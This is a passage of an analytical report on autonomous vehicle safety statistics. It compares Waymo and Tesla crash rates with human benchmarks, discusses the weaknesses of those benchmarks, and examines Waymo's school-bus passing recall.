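Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead left the human total unchanged and removed from the automated total the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

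They started with 1,692 Standing General Order records from July 2021 to December 2024, submitted by all the companies running Level 4 cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the incident was off the public road, was not really a crash, or happened while a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

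Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06. Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was higher, by 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

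The 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because it covers a broader set of crashes, including those with only property damage. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used quite different rates. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's injury rate at 0.28, compared with 0.67 in Waymo's own study, since they dropped many minor cases and covered an earlier period. Their human benchmark was lower by a similar proportion, at 1.49 compared with 3.77, so the percentage reductions came out nearly the same.

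In San Francisco, Waymo finds a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its best result among the three largest areas. The IIHS figures come to 76%, based on about five crashes. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study used the average for the whole urbanized area, while Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

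Waymo's approach is better in principle, since dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo also publishes the crash counts and mileage for each map cell, so others can repeat the calculation. But reasonable choices can change the benchmark by a factor of five, which makes it a poor basis for a precise percentage. The safer conclusion is that Waymo's cars in San Francisco have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, with a reduction probably between three-quarters and nine-tenths.

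Teoh and colleagues also divided two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes by which vehicle was behind. A driverless Waymo car was behind in only two, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. It was in front in 13, a rate 40% below the human one, though the interval just includes no difference. The weak front-to-rear result in Waymo's own table therefore mostly reflects other people driving into its cars. If Waymo's cars caused many of these crashes by braking abruptly, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, and there is no sign of that.

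The study is too small to settle some other questions, such as whether Waymo is safer around cyclists. Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's later figures, with nine injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, are much stronger evidence that it is safer.

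The IIHS data also provide a check on Waymo's count of serious crashes. By the end of 2024, Waymo's federal reports listed two police-reportable driverless crashes with a serious injury. If the three serious crashes Waymo counts include both deaths from 2025, Waymo can have counted only one of those two, perhaps because the police graded the other as less severe. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity. At that pace, there would be about 38 such crashes by June 2026, and nearly all of them would have to be serious to put Waymo's result in doubt.

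### Insurance claims

Liability claims are a better indication of who was legally responsible for a crash than police reports, which do not show it. When a driver injures somebody or damages their property, the victim can claim against the driver's insurance. Researchers at Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared how often such claims were made against Waymo and against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury.

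A later study by the same group covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to insure automated cars, reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general.

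Claims data have an advantage over police reports in this comparison because they do not depend on whether a driver calls the police or which crashes a researcher decides to count. They also leave out most crashes in which someone else hit a Waymo car, including the front-to-rear collisions that weaken Waymo's results elsewhere. This may be one reason the reductions are so large.

### Objections to the comparison

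Critics object that Waymo's benchmark is too easy to beat because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that these drivers are part of the current conditions it wants to improve on. It also wants to compare itself with sober drivers, but no one records how many miles sober and drunk people drive in each city. It uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver only in its simulations.

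Newer cars account for little of Waymo's advantage. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars had perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car. The evidence on drunk and distracted drivers is less direct. A careful driver would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo. Some people may drive that well, but the gap is too large to be explained by a small number of very bad drivers.

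Ride-hail drivers might be a fairer comparison, since they do the same work as Waymo's cars. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, Waymo and Cruise when Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's, so Waymo's record is not good evidence about other companies. Waymo says there are still no public data on ride-hail drivers that cover the range of outcomes it reports.

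Empty cars are a bigger problem. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no one aboard. Six of the 31 crashes of empty cars involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If all 64 cars had been occupied and the proportion for occupied cars had held, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's reduction, counting unknown outcomes on both sides, would fall from 75% to 66%.

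Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car. It has 82% fewer airbag crashes, the same as its reduction in injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes. Airbag deployments are probably the most reliable outcome in the comparison, because they also need no correction for unreported crashes and no judgment about how badly someone was hurt.

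Empty driving also adds miles to the denominator, and counting airbag deployments does not correct for this. A robotaxi has to drive to its next passenger, which adds miles that people driving themselves don't need. If about half of Waymo's miles are empty, as the IIHS sample suggests, each mile that a passenger travels takes about two miles of driving. For a passenger who would otherwise have driven, the 82% reduction would then be about 64%. Waymo publishes no mileage by occupancy, so this is only a rough estimate. Taxis with human drivers also drive empty between passengers, so the per-mile figure is the better guide for somebody who would otherwise have taken one.

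The 32% correction for underreporting is easier to deal with. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location, but without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. A harsher test compares Waymo's full injury rate of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49, which is not corrected for underreporting or adjusted for where Waymo drives. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its total includes minor injuries that a human driver might not have reported, but its rate is still 55% lower.

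Waymo's employees wrote most of this research, including the papers on the benchmarks, and they had an obvious interest in the result. The company replies that the papers were peer reviewed and that anyone can download the data. The IIHS study is stronger evidence of reliability because its three authors decided for themselves which crashes to count and used their own benchmark. But it is not wholly independent, because two of them helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers, and all three had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only company that publishes enough data for such a study.

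Overstated mileage could explain the whole 68% reduction only if Waymo had driven about a third of the miles it reported, which is hard to believe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not rely on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in all companies' driverless crashes with the mix for human drivers. This cannot show how often the cars crash, but if intersection crashes fall by more than other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of those that remain. The study reports that its results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues.

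The last objection is that Waymo pools many software versions. Waymo replies that researchers have long done the same for other technology, and even combine manufacturers to measure the effect of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has also stayed steady, at 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after both 170 million and 271 million. The last 100 million miles are more than a third of the total, so a large general decline in safety would have shown up in the latest figure, though a rare new fault would not.

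### Fewer crashes and "safe enough"

All these comparisons count crashes, so they miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in one. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, made this criticism of the IIHS study in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). His example was a Fourth of July traffic jam in which dozens of Waymo cars blocked streets in the city. Waymo cars have also illegally passed school buses, which is a more serious example.

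Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe", because a comparison with how people actually drive does not show how well a person could drive. Waymo also declines to conclude from its crash statistics that its service is safe. It judges whether each software version is "safe enough" in a review before release, then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

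## What do Tesla's vehicle safety reports establish?

Tesla's safety reports cover billions of miles, far more than Waymo has driven, but they establish less. On the same kinds of road, Teslas have about half as many serious crashes per mile when drivers use the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, as when they drive manually. The data can't show how much of that difference the software causes. Tesla's claim that FSD is seven to nine times safer than an average driver relies on a mismatched benchmark. The reports also don't show how FSD would perform alone, because a human always supervised it.

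FSD is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot, but Autopilot is mainly for highways, while FSD also drives on city streets.

### The quarterly Autopilot reports

In 2018 Tesla began publishing a short quarterly safety report that gave the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot and for cars driven by hand. Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, which Tesla said happens in nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. If Autopilot had switched off less than five seconds before the impact, Tesla still counted the crash as an Autopilot crash.

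For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles on Autopilot and gave the US average as one every 670,000 miles, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gave the figures a year later as 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and 993,000 without it.

Tesla gave no totals for crashes or miles in these reports, so outsiders could not calculate how much of a change between quarters was due to chance. It also compared Autopilot driving, which was mostly on highways, with driving on all kinds of roads. Highways have fewer crashes per mile, partly because they have no intersections or pedestrians.

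In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall (2023) estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage road type explains. He took the mileage split from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas. Their drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, but only 30% of their manual miles. He took the difference in risk from a separate study of about 3,500 volunteers driving their own cars, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

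With those numbers, Goodall could work out what each group's crash rate would be on the same mix of roads. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate was 0.239 crashes per million miles. If F is its rate on freeways, then

0.93 × F + 0.07 × 2.01 × F = 0.239

which gives an F of 0.223. The volunteers did 28% of their driving on freeways, and on that mix the Autopilot rate would be

0.28 × F + 0.72 × 2.01 × F = 0.386

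The same steps raise the manual rate only slightly, from 0.488 to 0.495. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over the eleven quarters Goodall studied, it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted Autopilot rate is higher than the manual rate.

Goodall also adjusted for age, because few Tesla owners are young and young drivers crash most. If Tesla owners had the same ages as US drivers generally, they would have crashed about 11% more often. Goodall did not compare Autopilot with the general public, because Tesla's threshold for a crash was too unclear to match with national data. The 10% figure is rough, since it depends on 28 cars driven mostly around Boston.

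### How road mix changes a crash rate

Tesla's own baselines suggest that road type matters even more than Goodall assumed. In November 2025, the company put the US average at one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. Suppose an average driver with no software does 80% of their driving on highways. In a million miles, they would have

0.8 / 1.5 + 0.2 / 0.505 = 0.533 + 0.396 = 0.929 major collisions

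which is one every 1.08 million miles. That is more than twice the non-highway figure of 505,000, although the driver is no better than anyone else.

By the same calculation, using the mileage split from the MIT study, an average driver with 93% highway miles would go 1.32 million miles between collisions, more than twice as far as the roughly 630,000 for a driver with 30%. In Goodall's data, the average distance between crashes was about 1.8 times as long with Autopilot as with manual driving, so on Tesla's baselines, road type alone could explain all of Autopilot's advantage. This is only a rough check, because the baselines are from a later period and Tesla may define highways differently.

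### The Full Self-Driving safety page

Tesla published those baselines on a new page about FSD alone. The page appeared a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called on companies to release more data (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). It improved on Tesla's earlier figures by separating highways from other roads, giving totals for crashes and miles, and leaving out Autopilot, whose easy highway miles had made those figures look better.

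Tesla calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and "minor" if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. It counts either kind as an FSD collision if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault.

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Owners had by then driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD worldwide. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that by July the figure was one major collision every 5.5 million miles, compared with one every 2.2 million for Teslas that people drove by hand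 with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It also reports that minor collisions happened every 1.6 million miles with FSD and every 717,000 without it.

With 830 collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the average distance between collisions is about 7% either way, so chance has little effect on the estimate. The doubts about Tesla's figures are all about what Tesla counts and what it compares the figures with.

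### Tesla's estimate for the average driver

Electrek reported that Tesla's page later put the US average at one major collision per 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look about eight times safer. By November 2026, the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

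No federal agency publishes a national rate for major collisions as Tesla defines them, so Tesla calculated its own. According to its note on method, it divided the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. It rejected a broader federal database because most of the crashes there only damaged property. But many towed cars have not deployed an airbag, so Tesla was comparing its own airbag crashes with a national rate that included a much wider range of crashes.

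A Reuters investigation of May 28, 2026, which Carrier Management (2026) republished, measured the effect. Tesla had been claiming that its cars went ten times farther between crashes with FSD or Autopilot than the average driver. The federal sample also records airbag deployments, so Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the average driver. The multiple fell to about three, and two other researchers checked the calculation. A similar correction would reduce Tesla's later claim of seven times to a little over two.

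Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because other biases remained. One is that Teslas are newer, averaging 4.1 years old against 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of every make have features that prevent crashes. In Tesla's own data for 2025, its early cars without active safety features had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, while Teslas with those features had 0.51 when driven manually and 0.20 with FSD. The early cars' rate was 5.9 times the rate with FSD, but it was also 2.3 times the rate of Teslas that had the safety features, even without FSD.

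The national estimate also contains a good deal of Tesla's own data. The federal sources don't divide crashes into highway and non-highway the way Tesla does, so the company applied the proportions from its manually driven cars. It estimated the average American's minor collisions in the same way. The highway baseline of 1.5 million miles therefore partly reflects the crash patterns of Tesla drivers.

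Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Tesla accepts in its note on method that its assumptions, including those about unreported crashes, may raise or lower its figure for the US average. It still calls the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable", citing mainly its comparison with manually driven Teslas.

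Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, took up the investigation in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether the agency had ever checked Tesla's claims, and urged it to make companies disclose their mileage and the data behind their safety statistics, neither of which the Standing General Order requires. NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

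### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

Tesla is right that its best evidence is the comparison within its own fleet, because the cars are similar and the same sensors record every crash. The fullest version is Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it prepared for European approval of FSD. The company says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. These are the major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025:

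| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Rate with FSD | Rate by hand, with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

The overall reduction of 61% is too high because drivers use FSD more on highways. If FSD kept its collision rate on each type of road but was used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its overall rate would be 0.262 and the reduction 48%. FSD cars would then go 1.9 times as far between major collisions as manually driven ones, rather than 2.5 times. The difference between FSD and manual driving is still substantial, and it is statistically significant on every type of road.

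The mix of roads can also make Tesla look worse. Motorhead argues that FSD became less safe in 2026, but also reports that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. At the 2025 crash rates for each road type, that change alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

Even on the same type of road, drivers choose when to use FSD. They may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, which would leave the hardest miles in the manual total. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving situation across the fleet. It tells European regulators to read the results as "observational associations", not as causal estimates, which is much more cautious than the language on its public page. FSD users may also differ from other drivers, for example in being able to afford the software. Tesla counts FSD miles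 only in cars with its Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group includes older cars.

Philip Koopman raised several of these problems in *New Tesla FSD safety data* when the public page appeared. He also objected to the five-second rule. A driver may take over in a dangerous situation and still crash ten seconds later, and Tesla would count that crash as manual driving. For this reason, the federal order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off.

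Misclassified crashes would change the FSD rate much more than the manual rate, because Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD and 12,668 without. Moving 100 from the manual group to FSD would raise the FSD rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Removing the whole difference at equal road mix would require moving about 370, almost as many as Tesla counted with FSD. The five-second rule is unlikely to account for that many by itself, but together with easier miles and newer cars, it might explain a large part of the difference.

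Koopman is also concerned that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. Missing crashes would make Tesla's rates look too low compared with the national average. They matter less when comparing FSD with manual driving, because a violent crash can destroy the equipment in either case. But Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD, so its reports can't show whether the reduction in airbag crashes extends to fatal ones.

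Outsiders can't fill these gaps from federal records. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, but it withholds the crash description in 99.9% of them as confidential business information (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). It also withholds the software version. There were a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). These totals combine FSD with Autopilot and don't include miles driven, so the record may only mean that people used the software more.

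Koopman concluded that the November page established "nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety, and that a fair comparison might find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. The road-by-road counts make that finding less likely. They at least partly address his objection about road type, and the remaining difference is large enough that the other biases would all have to be sizable to reverse it.

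Tesla's European results are too sparse to be conclusive. By July 2026, FSD had driven 23.8 million kilometers on non-highway roads in five EU countries, with six collisions, and Tesla called this 2.8 times as safe as manual driving. With so few collisions, the true multiple could be from about 1.3 to 7.6. Tesla's multiple for all European roads was then 5.2, and EVWire reports that it fell to 4.1 as the distance driven grew from 65 million to 102 million kilometers.

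### Separating the software from the driver

Even a perfect comparison would measure only how safe FSD and its drivers are together. For example, a hypothetical program A might make one mistake every 55,000 miles that would cause a major collision if the driver didn't correct it, and its drivers might correct 99% of these mistakes. Program B might make one such mistake every 550,000 miles, and its drivers might correct 90%. Both would have one major collision every 5.5 million miles, which is FSD's published figure, but without drivers A would have them ten times as often as B.

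Manually driven Teslas average 2.2 million miles between major collisions. Without a supervising driver, FSD would do at least as well only if supervising drivers now prevent no more than 60% of the major collisions it would otherwise have. If they prevent 90%, unsupervised FSD would have major collisions four times as often as manually driven Teslas. The published rate is consistent with either percentage.

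There is some evidence that drivers prevent serious crashes. Former Tesla employees who labeled video for training the software told Reuters that they had seen FSD fail to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks, with drivers taking over at the last second. Reuters did not see the clips, and the employees' recollections don't show how often this happens. Tesla tracks the distance between interventions, and one former employee quoted in Carrier Management said the figure, displayed in the office, "would go up and down like the stock market". Interventions are also an imperfect measure of prevented crashes, since drivers often take over when no crash was coming.

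In *Article 39*, Tesla argues that FSD should not be judged only by how well it executes maneuvers, because its safety design also includes the driver's ability to take over and the system that monitors the driver. This is a reasonable defense of a supervised product, but it also means that Tesla cannot use the product's safety record as evidence for removing the driver.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Only Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, can provide evidence about the software alone. At first these cars had human monitors too, one in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely.

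By January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Headlines called this "four times worse than humans". That implies human drivers crash about once every 230,000 miles, close to Tesla's estimate of how often the average American has a minor collision. But Tesla's estimate counts only impacts that change a car's speed by at least 5 mph, while the federal reports on robotaxis include much slighter incidents. In one report from Dallas, a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The headline comparison therefore repeats Tesla's own error in the opposite direction, by comparing a broad count of robotaxi crashes with a narrow count of human ones.

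The IIHS method, which kept only the 159 of 736 driverless crashes that an ordinary driver might have reported, gives a fairer estimate. The same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would be three, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with IIHS's rate of 4.06 for human drivers in Waymo's areas. Three crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so the Austin record did not show whether Tesla's robotaxis were better or worse than human drivers.

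Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Through September, its fully driverless cars had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles, and the cars with monitors had 19, according to Motorhead. The driverless rate is about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have together filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021 under the same federal order. Even if all of these were driverless Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 10 per million miles, and its real rate is probably lower. Tesla's driverless cars may crash more often than Waymo's, but 24 crashes are too few to be sure.

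Motorhead counts five of these crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since Tesla removed the monitors. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla told NHTSA that the automated system was engaged in all five.

The trend is unclear. The newsletter emphasizes the rise in driverless crashes from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla's head of AI put the fleet's unsupervised distance at just over 380,000 miles in late July. If the two mileage figures count the same thing, the distance grew about fivefold by the end of September while the crash total rose from nine to 24, so the crash rate fell. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times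 Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

Tesla claimed in July that there had been "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 miles. "Notable" is not a category in its safety reports, and at least six crashes had been reported by the end of June. If "notable" means major collisions, the result is unremarkable. People driving Teslas by hand have about 0.75 major collisions per million miles on non-highway roads, so they would have a 75% chance of covering the same distance without one.

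## How can a fleet with a good record have a serious known failure?

A fleet's crash rate weights each situation by the miles the fleet drives in it. If the cars fail badly in a situation they rarely encounter, the failure adds almost nothing to the rate, and until it causes a crash it adds nothing. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, and one drove into a flooded road. Tesla's FSD has crashed in glare, fog and dust. Nobody could have discovered these failures from the crash rates the two companies publish.

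### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Suppose an analyst divides all of a fleet's driving into situations. If s₁ is the share of miles in the first situation and r₁ is the crash rate there, and so on for the others, then

overall crash rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Imagine a situation that takes up one mile in 100,000, in which the fleet crashes once every 1,000 miles. The conditional failure rate is then 1,000 crashes per million miles, and the situation adds

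0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 crashes per million miles

to the overall rate. Waymo's rate for injury crashes is 0.67, and chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about 0.10 either way, which is ten times as much as the fault would add. Removing the fault would improve Waymo's 82% reduction by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Human drivers might crash only once every 100,000 miles in the same situation. The fleet would then be 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in that situation, while still having 82% fewer injury crashes overall. The fault could be much worse without cancelling the fleet's overall advantage. Human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo, and the fault would cancel that difference only if the cars crashed about once every three miles in the situation.

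At 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, the imaginary fault would cause two crashes a year. According to a headline in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times its present fleet. With five times the driving, the same fault would cause ten crashes a year, even though the rate would still be 0.01 per million miles.

Counting only severe crashes makes a severe fault slightly easier to see. If every crash from the imaginary fault caused a serious injury, the fault would add nearly three serious crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, almost doubling the current three. Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes than the 58 expected from human drivers.

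The formula also shows that an operator can reduce the harm by repairing the software, which lowers the conditional failure rate, or by keeping the cars away from the situation, which lowers the situation's share of the miles. Waymo relied on a software repair for school buses and on restrictions for floods.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a software release of August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes wrongly calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing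 or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the release, so those miles could not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down the other side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report of the Atlanta incident. That month, Waymo noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause. On October 30, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix between November 5 and 17.

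Meanwhile, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) was collecting video from cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the updates yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing them across its fleet until November 17.

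Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but would not suspend service. It said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

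In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo cars committed more violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

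The January 12 incident had a different immediate cause from the recalled fault. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus, then prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Fixing the software that kept cars from blocking buses would not prevent that mistake. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, so other violations may also have had different causes.

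On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed.

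NHTSA's finding is consistent with Waymo's claim to have improved. The fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the rollout, and perhaps ten times as many in the following year, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate per mile had fallen sharply. The rate does seem to have fallen in Austin, where the district's total rose only from 24 in mid-January to 25 in early April, according to a commentary by Harris (2026).

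But Austin's numbers don't account for NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after November 17. If the agency counted the 12 earlier citations that Waymo linked to the fault, it must have found at least 13 incidents after that date, and Austin recorded only about six in the months after the fix. The others presumably happened elsewhere or came from Waymo's own records. A lack of citations also doesn't prove that there were no violations, because police can issue a citation only if somebody sees or films the violation, and the first case that Waymo found led to no citation.

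None of these incidents ended in a collision, but there were too few of them to show that the risk is low. By the time of the recall, Austin had recorded 19 illegal passes and Atlanta six, for a total of 25. By the rule of three, after 25 passes without a collision, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 12% per pass.

Waymo has a better argument in its recall report, which is that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. Its cars have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected from human drivers. But a child walking out from in front of a bus can be hidden until it is too late to stop. Similarly, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, and no school bus was involved. NHTSA's *Waymo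 AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a school's drop-off hours.

### How often human drivers pass school buses

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and in Austin they do it thousands of times a year. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. There used to be 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, according to School Transportation News, and there are now a little over 7,000, or about 14 per bus. A district police official quoted by FOX 7 Austin compared Waymo's 24 violations with more than 7,000 in all, so Waymo accounted for about one in 300. In the January 12 incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

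Whether one in 300 is a lot depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. Harris compared violations per vehicle and found that about one in 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin had passed a bus, compared with one in four Waymo cars. Waymo's rate per vehicle is 65 times as high, but this comparison is crude because a Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, roughly five times as far as a typical American car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap to a factor of 13. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin also seldom go near one of the district's buses.

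Harris's figure of just over 100 Waymo cars is probably also too low. Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by the end of June 2026, which would average over 200,000 miles per car for a fleet of 100. More cars would mean fewer violations per car and a smaller gap.

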